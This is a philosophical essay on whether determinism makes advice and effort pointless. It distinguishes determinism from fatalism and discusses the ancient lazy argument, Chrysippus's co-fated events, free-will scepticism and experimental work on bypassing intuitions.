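# Does determinism make advice, persuasion and behaviour change pointless?

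## What determinism, fatalism and free-will scepticism claim

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If it is true, everything a person will think and do tomorrow already follows from how things are today. Some people infer that there is no point in giving advice, arguing with anyone or trying to break a habit. Philosophers have discussed versions of this inference since antiquity, mostly as a side issue in the dispute about free will. It relies on several ideas that people do not distinguish in everyday talk.

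### Determinism and fatalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a deterministic world has a well-defined state at every moment and laws that hold everywhere and always, and its state at any moment, together with those laws, logically entails its state at every later moment. Determinism is then the claim that a complete description of the world at some past time (P) and the laws of nature (L) together entail every truth about a later time (F).

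The encyclopedia gives the example of Ted, who sees a football game starting on television on a Saturday afternoon and goes to the fridge for a beer. The ordinary explanation is the game, his thirst and his pleasant memories of other Saturdays. If determinism is true, there is also a much longer explanation, in which the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that Ted gets his beer. Ted seems to have had nothing to do with the world in 1900, but it leads to the beer through his thirst and the game, which look like his own reasons. Much of the unease about determinism comes from looking only at the distant past.

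Determinism is not the same as predictability, though Pierre-Simon Laplace described it in terms of an intelligence that knows every force and position and so sees the whole future. In chaotic systems, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, so a finite being inside the world may be unable to forecast even a small part of it. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether determinism is true, but its strict truth may not matter much here. The encyclopedia describes a world where, once in a thousand years, a particle pops into existence without a cause somewhere within a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, but anyone worried that determinism threatens human freedom would have just as much reason to worry there.

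Fatalism is the thesis that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. A passenger who doesn't wear a seat belt because "if it's my time, it's my time" is a fatalist about the day of their death. Determinism and fatalism sound alike because both imply a fixed future, but they differ in how it is fixed.

Determinism does not entail fatalism. Suppose a doctor advises a smoker to quit. A fatalist about this smoker's health thinks the smoker will or won't get lung disease regardless of the advice and the cigarettes. Determinism gives no reason to think so. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature may be such that the smoker quits if given the advice and carries on smoking without it. The past settles whether the doctor gives the advice, so only one future is possible, but whether the smoker quits still depends on what the doctor said. In the same way, a vending machine can be fully deterministic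 even though which drink drops depends on which button you press.

Even if the advice was always going to come, it makes sense to ask what would have happened without it, although this means supposing that something earlier was different too. In the same way, an engineer can ask what a bridge would do under a load it will never carry, and the answer explains why the bridge is standing.

Fatalism also doesn't require determinism. According to the encyclopedia, gods could destine certain events in a world without deterministic laws. In a looser sense, also noted in the encyclopedia, everything that will happen is "already destined" to happen, given determinism and the actual past. This usage is harmless as long as one remembers that the smoker's decisions and their effects are among the destined events.

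Philosophers often give the word "fatalism" another meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* defines it as the view that people never have the power to act differently from the way they in fact act, which its defenders usually derive from logic or from God's foreknowledge. Whether determinism implies that kind of powerlessness is a serious and unsettled question. Even if it does, a smoker who was powerless to do anything but listen to the doctor and quit has still quit because of the doctor. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, separates several senses of the word, including the one used here, that human choice and action have no influence on what happens. Craig calls this view "barely coherent" on the face of it and suspects that it only expresses resignation. That seems right of fatalism about everything, since people's choices visibly change things constantly. Fatalism about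 a particular event, such as the day of a death, is at least intelligible, and it is the version people usually have in mind when they dismiss advice.

### Free will and what people deserve

Much of the disagreement about free will starts with its definition. Derk Pereboom, whose *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* is among the fullest defences of free-will scepticism, defines free will as the control over one's actions that a central kind of moral responsibility requires. This kind of responsibility rests on "basic desert". A person deserves blame in this sense simply for having done wrong while understanding that it was wrong, without any further justification, such as the good that blaming will do or the rules that reasonable people would agree to live by. Caruso (2014) sets out Pereboom's case step by step.

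If a colleague knowingly takes someone else's lunch from the office fridge, others might blame him for the sake of a result, such as getting him to stop, or because the office has agreed on a rule about the fridge. Someone who thinks he deserves blame in the basic sense thinks he deserves it just because he knowingly took the lunch, even if blaming him would achieve nothing.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Suppose a woman orders coffee because she likes it and nobody is forcing her. Many compatibilists think conditions like these are enough to make her choice free, even if her liking for coffee has causes that go back to before she was born. Compatibilists disagree over whether she must also have been able to order something else.

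Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarianism) hold that people have free will and that it requires choices not determined by factors beyond the person's control. On their view, if the woman ordered her coffee freely, it was still possible, given everything that had happened before, for her to order tea.

Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the control over their actions needed to deserve blame or praise. A sceptic can still object to the missing lunch, ask for the money back and buy a lock for the fridge, but denies that the colleague deserves, in the basic sense, to suffer for it. Some statements of the position are more tentative. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom, in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, describe a family of views that "take seriously the possibility" that human beings lack this control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism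 About Moral Responsibility* counts Spinoza, Schopenhauer, Nietzsche and the lawyer Clarence Darrow among earlier sceptics.

The traditional sceptic was a hard determinist, someone who believes that determinism is true and that it rules out free will. Pereboom's scepticism, which he calls hard incompatibilism, does not depend on determinism. He reaches it through an argument by elimination that covers both deterministic and indeterministic worlds.

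Pereboom argues against compatibilism by comparing determinism to manipulation. If other people had secretly caused someone to make a decision, we would not think that the person deserved blame for it, and Pereboom finds no relevant difference when the causes are natural and equally beyond the person's control. He answers libertarians separately because they disagree about how undetermined decisions come about. Some say that earlier events, such as a person's desires, cause the decision without making it inevitable. Pereboom replies that nothing about the person then settles which way the decision goes. A smoker's craving and fear of illness both leave the decision open, and the smoker does not settle which of them prevails. Other libertarians say that free choices have no causes at all, and Pereboom objects that they cannot explain how the person controls the choice. Still others say that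 the person, as distinct from any event in the person, causes the decision. Pereboom grants that this might supply the right kind of control, but he thinks that it is incompatible with our best physical theories.

Each of these steps has critics, and the manipulation argument in particular is only as strong as the claim that being shaped by ordinary causes is relevantly like being manipulated by neuroscientists. If Pereboom is right, people would still lack the kind of free will he denies even if the laws of nature were partly random. The physicist Sean Carroll (2026), in *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*, says more generally that determinism and free will are separate questions, so accepting or rejecting one does not settle the other.

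Pereboom holds that his scepticism about free will is wholly compatible with rational deliberation about what to do. The philosopher Gregg Caruso, in *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), writes that it does not call for "moral passivity or fatalism". Sceptics of this kind accept that the smoker acts, learns things from the doctor, weighs them up and decides, but deny that the smoker who fails to quit deserves, in the basic sense, to be blamed for it.

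### Why the question is live

Robert Sapolsky's *Determined* (2023) brought the subject to a wide public. Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, argues that genes, hormones, upbringing and circumstances leave no room for free will. He illustrates determinism with a graduation ceremony where a member of the grounds crew is emptying the bins. If that worker and one of the graduates had swapped genes, time in the womb and childhoods, he argues, they would have swapped places too. He told the Los Angeles Times (2023), "We've got no free will. Stop attributing stuff to us that isn't there." The newspaper added that most neuroscientists and philosophers, and the great majority of the public, disagree with him.

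In his review of *Determined*, John Martin Fischer complains that the book neither defines free will nor argues against compatibilism. On his reading, it just assumes that "free will" means something that requires determinism to be false. Fischer is himself a compatibilist, but his complaint is fair. If free will by definition requires a neuron that fires independently of its whole biological past, then it is not something compatibilists believe in.

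Fischer also notes that Sapolsky goes further than Pereboom. He reads Sapolsky as claiming that we are not agents at all, in the sense of being active, that things just happen to us, and that our moral behaviour changes without our actively changing it. This is a much larger claim than the denial of basic desert, and it gives more reason to worry that advice is pointless. Sapolsky expects life without belief in free will to be enormously difficult, but he does not think it has to end in "pointlessness", and he has an account of how people change.

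The latest large survey of philosophers' views on free will dates from 2020. Of the 1,758 who answered, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will, according to PhilPeople's *Free will* results page. Another 4.6% were undecided. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be representative. In a narrower set of departments that allows a comparison with 2009, support for compatibilism rose from 59.1% to 62.8% and denial of free will fell from 12.2% to 10.0%, so scepticism was not gaining ground in these departments before *Determined* was published. The figures do not show how many philosophers think determinism is true, because compatibilism is only a view about what would follow if it were.

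### The two arguments

The pointlessness argument, applied to the smoker, runs as follows.

1. Determinism is true, so the past and the laws of nature already fix whether the smoker will quit.
2. If the past and the laws already fix whether the smoker will quit, nothing the doctor says makes any difference to it.
3. Advice that makes no difference to what happens has no purpose.
4. Therefore, advising the smoker has no purpose.

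The same argument applies to the smoker's choice between the two publications, with "which one the smoker picks" in place of the doctor's advice. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Whether determinism is true is an open question, but the main problem is premise 2, which is fatalism about the smoker and does not follow from determinism. The ancient lazy argument reasons in a similar way from fate, rather than natural law, to the conclusion that a sick person has no reason to call a doctor.

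Free-will scepticism does not supply premise 2 either. A sceptic like Pereboom is not committed to determinism, and the claim that the smoker would not deserve blame for carrying on does not imply that the smoker cannot take in what the doctor says. That would require the further premise that only people who deserve praise and blame can learn from advice, but small children learn from advice without deserving either.

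The practical-consequences argument takes no position on whether determinism is true.

1. Telling the smoker that free will is an illusion is likely to weaken the smoker's belief in free will.
2. People whose belief in free will weakens tend to behave worse or to try less hard.
3. We should not tell people things that are likely to make them behave worse or try less hard.
4. Therefore, the smoker should not be told that free will is an illusion.

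Premises 1 and 2 are psychological claims, so experiments can provide evidence for or against them. An article in the magazine Rationale describes the research behind the worry, in which people whose belief in free will had been undermined cheated more, behaved more aggressively and helped less. Its author thinks this picture is incomplete and misleading. Premise 3 is a moral claim, and it is too strong as it stands, because a doctor may have to deliver a discouraging diagnosis.

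Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only about what to say to the smoker. Someone could consistently believe that free will is an illusion and keep quiet about it. Some people want to go further and reject scepticism because of its effects, but that requires the additional premise that a belief's bad effects are a reason to think it false. Sapolsky suspects that many compatibilists rely on something like this and believe in free will because the alternative would be "a total downer". Fischer denies this in his own case, saying that his grounds for thinking compatibilism true have nothing to do with how desirable it would be.

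## The argument that effort is useless if the future is fixed

Greek philosophers called an early form of this argument the *argos logos*, the lazy or idle argument. Critics used it against the Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC and taught that fate, an unbroken series of causes, settles everything that happens. According to Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, two ancient texts preserve the argument in almost identical form, one by the Christian writer Origen and the other Cicero's *De Fato* (On Fate), a dialogue of 44 BC. Cicero's version runs as follows.

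1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

According to this argument, seeing a doctor is pointless because a patient who is going to recover doesn't need one, and a patient who isn't can't be helped. Cicero remarks that anyone who followed this reasoning would do nothing at all in life. The same reasoning applies to a smoker deciding whether to take advice.

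Cicero also points out that the argument can be stated without the word "fate". If it has been true from all eternity that you will recover, then by the same reasoning you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. This version is also a problem for people who don't believe in fate or determinism, because it assumes only that statements about the future are already true or false.

That version goes back to chapter 9 of Aristotle's *On Interpretation*, which predates the Stoic school. Aristotle imagines that ten thousand years ago one person predicted an event and another denied that it would happen. One of them was right. If the prediction was true when it was made, it can seem that the event could not fail to happen, and then "there would be no need to deliberate or to take trouble". Aristotle thought this absurd, because people plainly do bring things about by deliberating. The Stanford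 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* sets out the most common reading, on which he avoids the conclusion by denying that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today.

This escape doesn't achieve much. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, observes that the fatalist can begin again with "either this statement is going to become true or it is going to become false" and carry on as before. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, had a better answer. He accepted that predictions are already true or false but denied that their truth makes anything happen. The encyclopedia's example is a man who gets cancer, has treatment, recovers and dies of something else at 100. Anyone who said in 2020 that he would not die of cancer was already right, but he recovered because of the treatment, not because the prediction was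 true.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The argument goes wrong when it moves from "you will recover" to "you will recover whether or not you call a doctor". The second claim has two possible meanings. The *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005), a philosophy blog post, distinguishes them.

On the weak reading, "whether or not you call a doctor" adds nothing. If you will recover, then you will recover, and that remains so whatever else is true, including that you will call a doctor. With *p* for "you will recover" and *q* for "you will call a doctor", the claim is

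p → ((q ∨ ¬q) → p)

where the arrow means only that the first part is not true while the second is false. This is a truth of logic. It holds even for a patient with pneumonia who will recover only because a doctor is going to prescribe antibiotics.

On the strong reading, the claim is that you would recover even if you didn't call. This is false for the patient with pneumonia.

The conclusion follows only on the strong reading, because calling a doctor is pointless only if it has no influence on recovery. Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus ... a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument*, explains that this means the doctor wasn't necessary for a patient who will recover, and that calling one would not have been enough for a patient who won't. Neither claim follows from the fact that the patient will or won't recover. So the premises are true on the weak reading but don't support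 the conclusion, while on the strong reading they support it but are often false. The second premise of the pointlessness argument, about the smoker, rests on the same mistake.

The mistake is common. In *Fate, Fatalism, and Agency in Stoicism* (1999), Susan Sauvé Meyer describes it as the usual error of students thinking about determinism for the first time. David Buller, in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995), notes that modern philosophers have paid more attention to Richard Taylor's 1962 argument for fatalism, but that the lazy argument has lasted far longer.

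Dummett recalls a version of this argument that was popular in London during the bombing, when people said of a particular bomb that it "had my number on it". When the siren sounds and someone sets off for the shelter, the fatalist says that either a bomb is going to kill them or it isn't, so their precautions will be either ineffective or superfluous.

Dummett's reply is unusual because he accepts the fatalist's weak reading of "if" statements, on which any such statement with a false first half counts as true. Suppose you go to the shelter and survive. The fatalist may then say, "If you do not take precautions, you will not be killed." But on the same reading, "If you do not take precautions, you will be killed" is also true, because you did take precautions. The two statements don't conflict, so the fatalist can't use the first to rule out the second, which is the reason for going to the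 shelter.

This shows that the fatalist's inference is invalid, but it is a weaker account of what makes a precaution effective. If you wear lucky socks and survive the raid, then "if you wear the socks, you will survive" and "if you don't, you will be killed" are both true in the thin sense, but nobody would conclude that the socks worked. To distinguish taking shelter from wearing the socks, we need the strong reading and evidence about what happens to people who don't take shelter.

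### Simple and co-fated events

Cicero reports that Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, replied by distinguishing simple events from connected ones. He called an outcome "co-fated" if it was fixed together with the action that brings it about. If it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, nobody can add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because it is fated both that he will sleep with his wife and that she will bear Oedipus. Similarly, if Milo will wrestle at the Olympic games, it would be silly to conclude that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, it may be just as much fated that you will call the doctor as that you will recover.

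The case of Milo is a little too easy, because wrestling without an opponent is impossible by definition, whereas people often get better without a doctor. Hildebrandt (2022), in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism*, concludes that Chrysippus must have meant that an outcome is co-fated with whatever it depends on in the particular case, not only with actions without which it could never come about. Ferreira discusses an example that fits this reading better, in which someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring without taking a punch. It would be absurd to infer that he can fight with his arms down, because the prediction was based on how well he guards himself.

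Diogenianus, an Epicurean critic of Chrysippus, thought this amounted to giving up fate. By "fate", he said, people mean what happens whether we want it or not, and if a cloak survives because its owner looks after it, then fate didn't preserve it. He has a point about the word. In the terms used here, Chrysippus was a determinist and not a fatalist, and Diogenianus wanted to keep the word "fate" for fatalism. But his objection doesn't support the lazy argument, which depends on the cloak surviving even if its owner neglects it.

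Chrysippus allowed that some events are simple, and for these the lazy conclusion is right. In Cicero, his example is that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. This has puzzled scholars, because the day someone dies seems to depend on many things. David Sedley connects the example with a dream Socrates had in prison, which Socrates took to foretell his death on the third day. Sedley suggests that Socrates would have died that day whatever he chose. If he had escaped, he might have fallen ill on the road, or the Athenians might have caught him. Susanne Bobzien objects that on this view we can't tell which events are simple, so a sick person could always say that their death might be one of them. She suggests that Cicero or his source may have altered the example, and that in the original it was fated only that Socrates, being mortal, would die.

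Her objection matters outside the study of ancient texts. People can't look up which events are simple, but they can find out whether an outcome varies with what they do. Resignation is reasonable when it doesn't, or when it varies too little to justify the effort. Even then, resignation should be limited to that outcome. A patient whose illness no treatment affects has good reason to stop paying for treatments, but their pain may still depend on whether they ask for morphine.

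### What calling the doctor is worth

The lazy argument gives no more reason to stay in bed than to get up, since by its reasoning you will recover or not either way. Bailly makes roughly this point in *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of university course notes on Stoicism. To get a reason for doing nothing, we have to add that effort has a drawback. In a stronger version of the argument, not calling a doctor is better whether or not the patient is going to recover, because the patient ends up with the same health and saves the fee.

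Suppose that recovery is worth 100 to the patient and that the doctor costs 5.

| | Patient recovers | Patient does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the doctor | 95 | −5 |
| Does not call | 100 | 0 |

The patient should call the doctor if that raises the chance of recovery enough, even though not calling is better by 5 in both columns. For example, if the chance of recovery is 0.9 with a doctor and 0.4 without, calling is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × (−5) = 85, and not calling is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.

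Comparing the options column by column is misleading here because the patient's decision affects which column they are likely to end up in. If the chance of recovery, *p*, were the same either way, calling would be worth 100*p* − 5 and not calling 100*p*, and the lazy argument would be right. But *p* is 0.9 for those who call and 0.4 for those who don't. The column-by-column argument leaves out the comparison that matters, between recovering with a doctor (95) and not recovering without one (0). With these values, calling is worthwhile whenever the doctor raises the chance of recovery by more than 0.05.

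The *'Idle Argument' Essay* gives a military example, which it credits to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. If we are going to win the battle, it is better to send a small force, because the victory will be more glorious. If we are going to lose, it is better to send a small force, because fewer soldiers will die. So it is better to send a small force. No general should accept this, since a large force may be the reason for the victory. The argument would be sound if the outcome would be the same whatever force the army sent, but that doesn't follow from the fact that the army will either win or lose.

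None of this requires chance to be a basic feature of the world. In a deterministic world, 0.9 can mean that out of every hundred patients with these symptoms who call a doctor, ninety recover. Which patients recover depends on details that neither they nor their doctors know.

### When the lazy conclusion is right

Figures like these can arise even when the doctor's treatment does nothing. Suppose that people with a strong constitution have the energy to call the doctor and would usually recover by themselves, while everyone else stays at home and does badly. All the strong patients call, and 90% of them recover. None of the others call, and 40% of them recover. Anyone who looked only at the records would find the same 0.9 and 0.4 as before and would work out the same 85 and 40.

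This time the patient should not call. A strong patient has a 0.9 chance of recovery either way, so calling is worth 85 and not calling 90. For a weak patient the values are 35 and 40. Calling lowers the value by 5 in both cases. It is a sign that a patient will recover, but it doesn't help them recover, because their constitution was settled before they considered calling.

A randomised trial can distinguish the two situations. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are strong and half weak, and a coin toss decides whether each one sees the doctor. Each group of about 500 will then have about 250 strong patients and 250 weak ones. If the treatment is useless, about 225 of the strong and 100 of the weak will recover in each group, which is 65% of the group. If the treatment makes the difference, about 90% of the patients who see the doctor will recover, against about 40% of those who don't. The trial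 works because the coin toss breaks the link between a patient's constitution and whether they see the doctor. The toss can itself be determined, as long as its causes have nothing to do with the patient's health.

Dummett describes a similar test. The young men of a tribe spend two days travelling to a lion hunt, two days hunting and two days returning. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over by the last two. He says that an earlier chief stopped after four days, with disastrous results. Dummett suggests asking the chief to dance after he has heard that the young men were cowards. If he can, then dancing doesn't guarantee their bravery. If his legs won't move, then it looks as if their bravery makes the dancing possible, and he has mistaken a sign for a cause. Dummett also shows that a determined chief could survive many such tests, for instance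 if the reports of cowardice kept turning out to be false. As with the coin, the idea is to get someone to act when the suspected hidden cause would not have led them to.

The same question arises about advice. If smokers who ask for advice quit more often than those who don't, this may be because the ones who ask had already half decided to quit. The advice might then be useless, but not because of determinism.

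### Deliberation and the settled outcome

Alexander of Aphrodisias, a follower of Aristotle who wrote around AD 200, applied the lazy argument to deliberation, or reasoning about what to do. If earlier causes settle what we do, he argued, then after deliberating we must do what we would have done anyway, and we gain only the fact of having deliberated. Hildebrandt quotes him comparing human action, on the Stoic view, to a fire heating and a stone falling.

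The claim that determinism makes deliberation pointless is a version of the lazy argument, with deliberating in place of calling the doctor. Suppose someone gets a job offer and feels like accepting it on the spot, but then works out the rent in the new city and turns it down. If determinism is true, it was settled that they would do the sums and turn the offer down, but without the sums they would have accepted. The fire and the stone are poor comparisons for a person, because neither has beliefs that a calculation could change. Chrysippus compared a person to a rolling cylinder, but he did so to make a different point, about how much of an action comes from the person's own character.

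Alexander is right about some decisions. Someone who has already made up their mind may weigh the options anyway and reach the same conclusion, in which case they could have skipped the deliberation. But determinism doesn't make this true of every decision. Alexander also argued that believing in determinism is too risky even if we can't tell whether it is true, and that argument doesn't depend on this mistake.

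Tad Brennan, a modern critic, thinks Chrysippus's reply fails. One of his objections, which Bailly summarises, is that a patient would have to know that calling the doctor now is necessary for recovery to use the idea of co-fated events, and people almost never know such things. The patient might recover without a doctor, or after calling one tomorrow.

The premise is true, but the patient doesn't need to know that a doctor is necessary for recovery. In the calculation above, four patients in ten recover without a doctor, and it is still worth 5 to raise the chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.9. Bailly similarly answers that we should place our bets where they are most likely to win. Chrysippus's examples may invite the objection, since Milo can't wrestle without an opponent. The objection does count against a patient who wants certainty before acting.

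Brennan's other objection is more serious. He argues that saying the call and the recovery are fated together only adds another link to the chain, as unbreakable as the rest. He imagines people trapped in a rocket that is heading for the sun. Learning that they are also fated to cross the orbits of Venus and then Mercury is no comfort to them. If the outcome is settled, trying can't improve the odds, and so, in Brennan's words, "you get a better pay-off by not trying than by trying".

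But nothing the passengers do affects the rocket's course. For them the crash is a simple event, and Chrysippus would agree that they can't avert it. A patient's phone call does affect the illness. The patient can't change the future from what it is going to be into something else, but nobody could do that even if determinism were false. The patient can still call the doctor, and so recover when they would otherwise have died. A being who knew everything would put the chance of recovery at either 1 or 0, but it would get that figure partly by knowing whether the patient was going to call.

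Brennan supports his case by comparing fate to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box, or take the box and an extra $1,000. Scientists whose predictions are nearly always right have put $1,000,000 in the box only if they predicted that you would leave the $1,000. People who take only the box nearly always end up rich, but the contents are settled before you choose, so it seems that you may as well take the $1,000 too. Brennan matches fate with the scientists and making an effort with leaving the $1,000. The comparison suits the patients with strong and weak constitutions, where a fact that is already settled produces both the choice and the good result, but not a patient who needs antibiotics, whose choice itself helps to produce the result.

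A defender of Brennan could reply that under determinism there is always such a fact, namely the complete state of the world a thousand years ago. That state either leads to recovery or doesn't, and no phone call can affect it, so not calling is better by 5 in either case, just as it is with the patient's constitution. But this comparison requires the same ancient state to go with both calling and not calling. A constitution can go with either, since a strong patient whom the coin sends home without seeing a doctor is still strong. Under determinism, the complete state of the world a thousand years ago, together with the laws of nature, allows only one of the two acts. If it leads to recovery by way of the doctor, no possible course of events has that same past, the same laws and no phone call, so the table can have no entry for "recovers without calling". It is still difficult to explain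 what "if I had not called" means in a deterministic world. But the lazy argument works only if the patient would be just as well off without the doctor, and the fixed past gives no reason to believe that.

Soto makes a different objection, that Chrysippus explains how actions can have effects but not why someone who believes in fate would feel moved to act. Chrysippus's reply doesn't supply a motive. A patient who doesn't care about getting well will not call a doctor, whatever they think about fate. But most patients want to get well, and the lazy argument was supposed to show them that calling would be no use. Once that argument fails, patients who believe in fate have as much reason to call as anyone else who wants to recover.

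## How advice and persuasion work on a determined mind

In his old age, Diogenes of Oinoanda, an Epicurean of the second century AD, covered the wall of a public colonnade with philosophy. His town was in what is now south-west Turkey. In the surviving fragments, known as *The Epicurean Inscription*, he explains that if only a handful of people were in a bad way, he would advise them one at a time. But false beliefs had spread like a plague, so he was putting his "medicines" where everyone could read them.

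In fragment 54, which Martin Ferguson Smith translated in 1992, Diogenes attacks the view that necessity governs everything. He mainly objects that "if fate is believed in, all admonition and censure are nullified". He adds that nobody could justly punish even the wicked, because they would not be responsible for their actions. He thinks Epicurus solved the problem by discovering that atoms have a free, swerving movement.

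Admonition and censure differ, though one sentence can do both. A doctor who tells a smoker "you should stop" is admonishing, and says it because the smoker may stop as a result. A doctor who says "you brought this on yourself" is censuring, which may also be an attempt to get the smoker to stop, or may instead be a claim about what the smoker deserves. If nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, censure based on desert has no justification, but admonition is unaffected because it doesn't depend on desert.

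Even punishment can have a forward-looking purpose, because a threat can deter someone whose choices have causes. Schopenhauer thought that people's actions were inevitable, but he still defended the criminal law, describing the threat of punishment as a "counter-motive to the crime that has not yet been committed" (quoted in Ari Belenkiy's 2024 review of Sapolsky's *Determined*). Whether it is fair to punish people for the sake of deterrence is a separate question.

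The swerve wouldn't help Diogenes anyway. He wanted people to read his wall, understand it and stop fearing death, which required their minds to respond to his words fairly dependably. An uncaused movement of atoms is no more likely to help a reader accept the argument than to make them forget it. His own comparison with medicine fits determinism better, since nobody thinks a medicine works only if the patient's body has free will.

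### From message to action

The main reply to the pointlessness argument is that a message works by changing the mind it reaches. Let *s* stand for a person's internal state at some moment, meaning their beliefs, desires, habits and skills, and let *x* stand for a message. Then

next state = f(s, x)

action = g(state)

Here f is the rule by which a message changes a person's state, and g is the rule by which a state leads to an action. If determinism is true of this person, each rule gives exactly one result for each input. (Other influences, such as a bad night's sleep, can count as part of *x*.)

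Take a 60-year-old smoker who cares about her health but thinks the damage is already done. As a simplification, suppose she will quit if the benefit she expects exceeds the effort. She gives good health a value of 10, thinks quitting has a 0.2 chance of securing it, and rates the effort at 5. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is less than 5, so she keeps smoking.

Her doctor now tells her that people who stop at 60 tend to live longer than people who carry on. She trusts the doctor, and her estimate rises to 0.7. The expected benefit is now 7, which is more than 5, so she quits. If the doctor had talked about the weather instead, her estimate would have stayed at 0.2 and she would have gone on smoking. The rules f and g are the same in both cases and involve no chance, so the difference in what she does comes from what she hears.

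The second premise of the pointlessness argument was that nothing the doctor says makes any difference, which here means that *f* gives the same result whatever *x* is. That may be true of a smoker who is asleep, or who stopped listening to doctors years ago, but it doesn't follow from *f* giving only one result for each message.

The same advice can have different effects on different people. A second smoker starts with the same beliefs but finds quitting harder, with an effort of 9. The doctor's advice raises the expected benefit from 2 to 7, which is still less than 9, so he goes on smoking. The advice can still make a difference later. If nicotine patches reduce the effort to 6, he will quit, but without the advice he wouldn't have, because the expected benefit would still be 2. A third smoker already believed everything the doctor said. Advising her is pointless because it tells her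 nothing new, not because her choices are determined.

Even though people don't decide whether to quit by multiplying two numbers, and a real person's f is too complicated to write down, the reply requires only that f depend on what the message says. Tom Clark's *What's Wrong With Determinism?* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker making the same point. Pinker writes that choosing is a real process in the brain that selects behaviour according to its foreseeable consequences, and that it responds to information including "the exhortations of other people".

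### The cylinder and the push

Chrysippus had an early form of this idea. The Stoics held that an action begins with an impression, the way something appears to a person, and that the person then accepts or rejects it. Their critics objected that impressions come from outside us, so if they cause our actions, nothing we do is up to us.

In Cicero's *On Fate*, Chrysippus answers with a cylinder and a spinning top. Neither moves until somebody pushes it, but their shapes explain why one rolls and the other spins. Similarly, two people may hear the same insult, and one hits back while the other laughs because their characters differ. The push corresponds to *x* and the shape to the person's state.

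Alexander of Aphrodisias later used the image against the Stoics. In the passage that Hildebrandt quotes, he groups the cylinder with the fire and the stone as things that can't do anything but what they do. But even if the cylinder couldn't have done anything else, its shape may still have helped to decide what it did. Chrysippus also wanted to show that people are responsible for their actions. A free-will sceptic can reject that and still accept what he says about shape.

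The comparison between a person and a rolling cylinder is weakest for advice. A push sets the cylinder rolling but doesn't change its shape, whereas good advice changes what the person is like, so that they respond differently next time. A cylinder of wet clay would be a closer comparison, because every push dents it and changes how it rolls afterwards.

### Whether the advice is really the cause

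Someone may accept all this and still feel that the doctor's words didn't really cause the smoker to quit, because the distant past had determined both the words and the quitting. Whether that worry is justified depends on what a cause is.

On the interventionist account, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003), one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. A falling barometer comes before a storm, but pushing the needle up doesn't prevent the storm, so the barometer doesn't cause it. An intervention must change the supposed cause without affecting the outcome by some other route, and it must not depend on anything else that influences the outcome.

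The coin toss in a randomised trial is an intervention of this kind, even if the toss is determined. If smokers who get advice then quit at a higher rate than those who don't, the advice is a cause of their quitting.

The distant past may count as a cause too, since a different past could have led to a different outcome. But the doctor's advice is still a cause. When a row of dominoes falls, the first is a cause of the last one's falling, and so is the fifth, because the last would not have fallen if the fifth had been removed.

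### Bypassing

Advice would be pointless if people's actions didn't depend on their beliefs and desires at all. Philosophers call this bypassing. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias say it happens when a person ends up acting "regardless of what she had thought, wanted, or tried to do". A device in the smoker's brain that stopped her hand whenever she reached for a cigarette would bypass her beliefs and desires in this way. She would still want to smoke and still think it was too late to quit, and nothing anyone said to her would make a difference.

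Determinism doesn't imply that people are like this, but many people seem to think it does. Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, used this idea to explain why survey participants so often say that nobody in a deterministic universe could be free. In earlier surveys by Nahmias and other colleagues, most participants had said the opposite. Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, then compared the two kinds of survey.

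Some of their participants read Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe's description of a "Universe A", where past events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries, so that the decision "had to happen". The others read about a "Universe C", which repeatedly restarts from the same conditions with the same laws, and where everyone makes the same decisions every time. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements on a six-point scale. Three were about whether people in that universe could have free will, be fully morally responsible and deserve blame. The other four were about bypassing. One was that "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing", and the rest were similar statements about wants, beliefs and control.

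The more people agreed with the bypassing statements, the less freedom and responsibility they allowed (a correlation of −0.73). Readers of the Universe A description were more likely to deny freedom, but once Murray and Nahmias accounted for the bypassing answers, which description people had read no longer mattered. The researchers concluded that people deny freedom in Universe A largely because they mistake determinism for bypassing.

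David Rose and Nichols object in *The Lesson of Bypassing* that the statistics fit the opposite causal order equally well. Perhaps people first decide that nobody in Universe A is free, and agree with the bypassing statements as a result. Murray and Nahmias later ran the analysis in that direction and found that it also fit the data.

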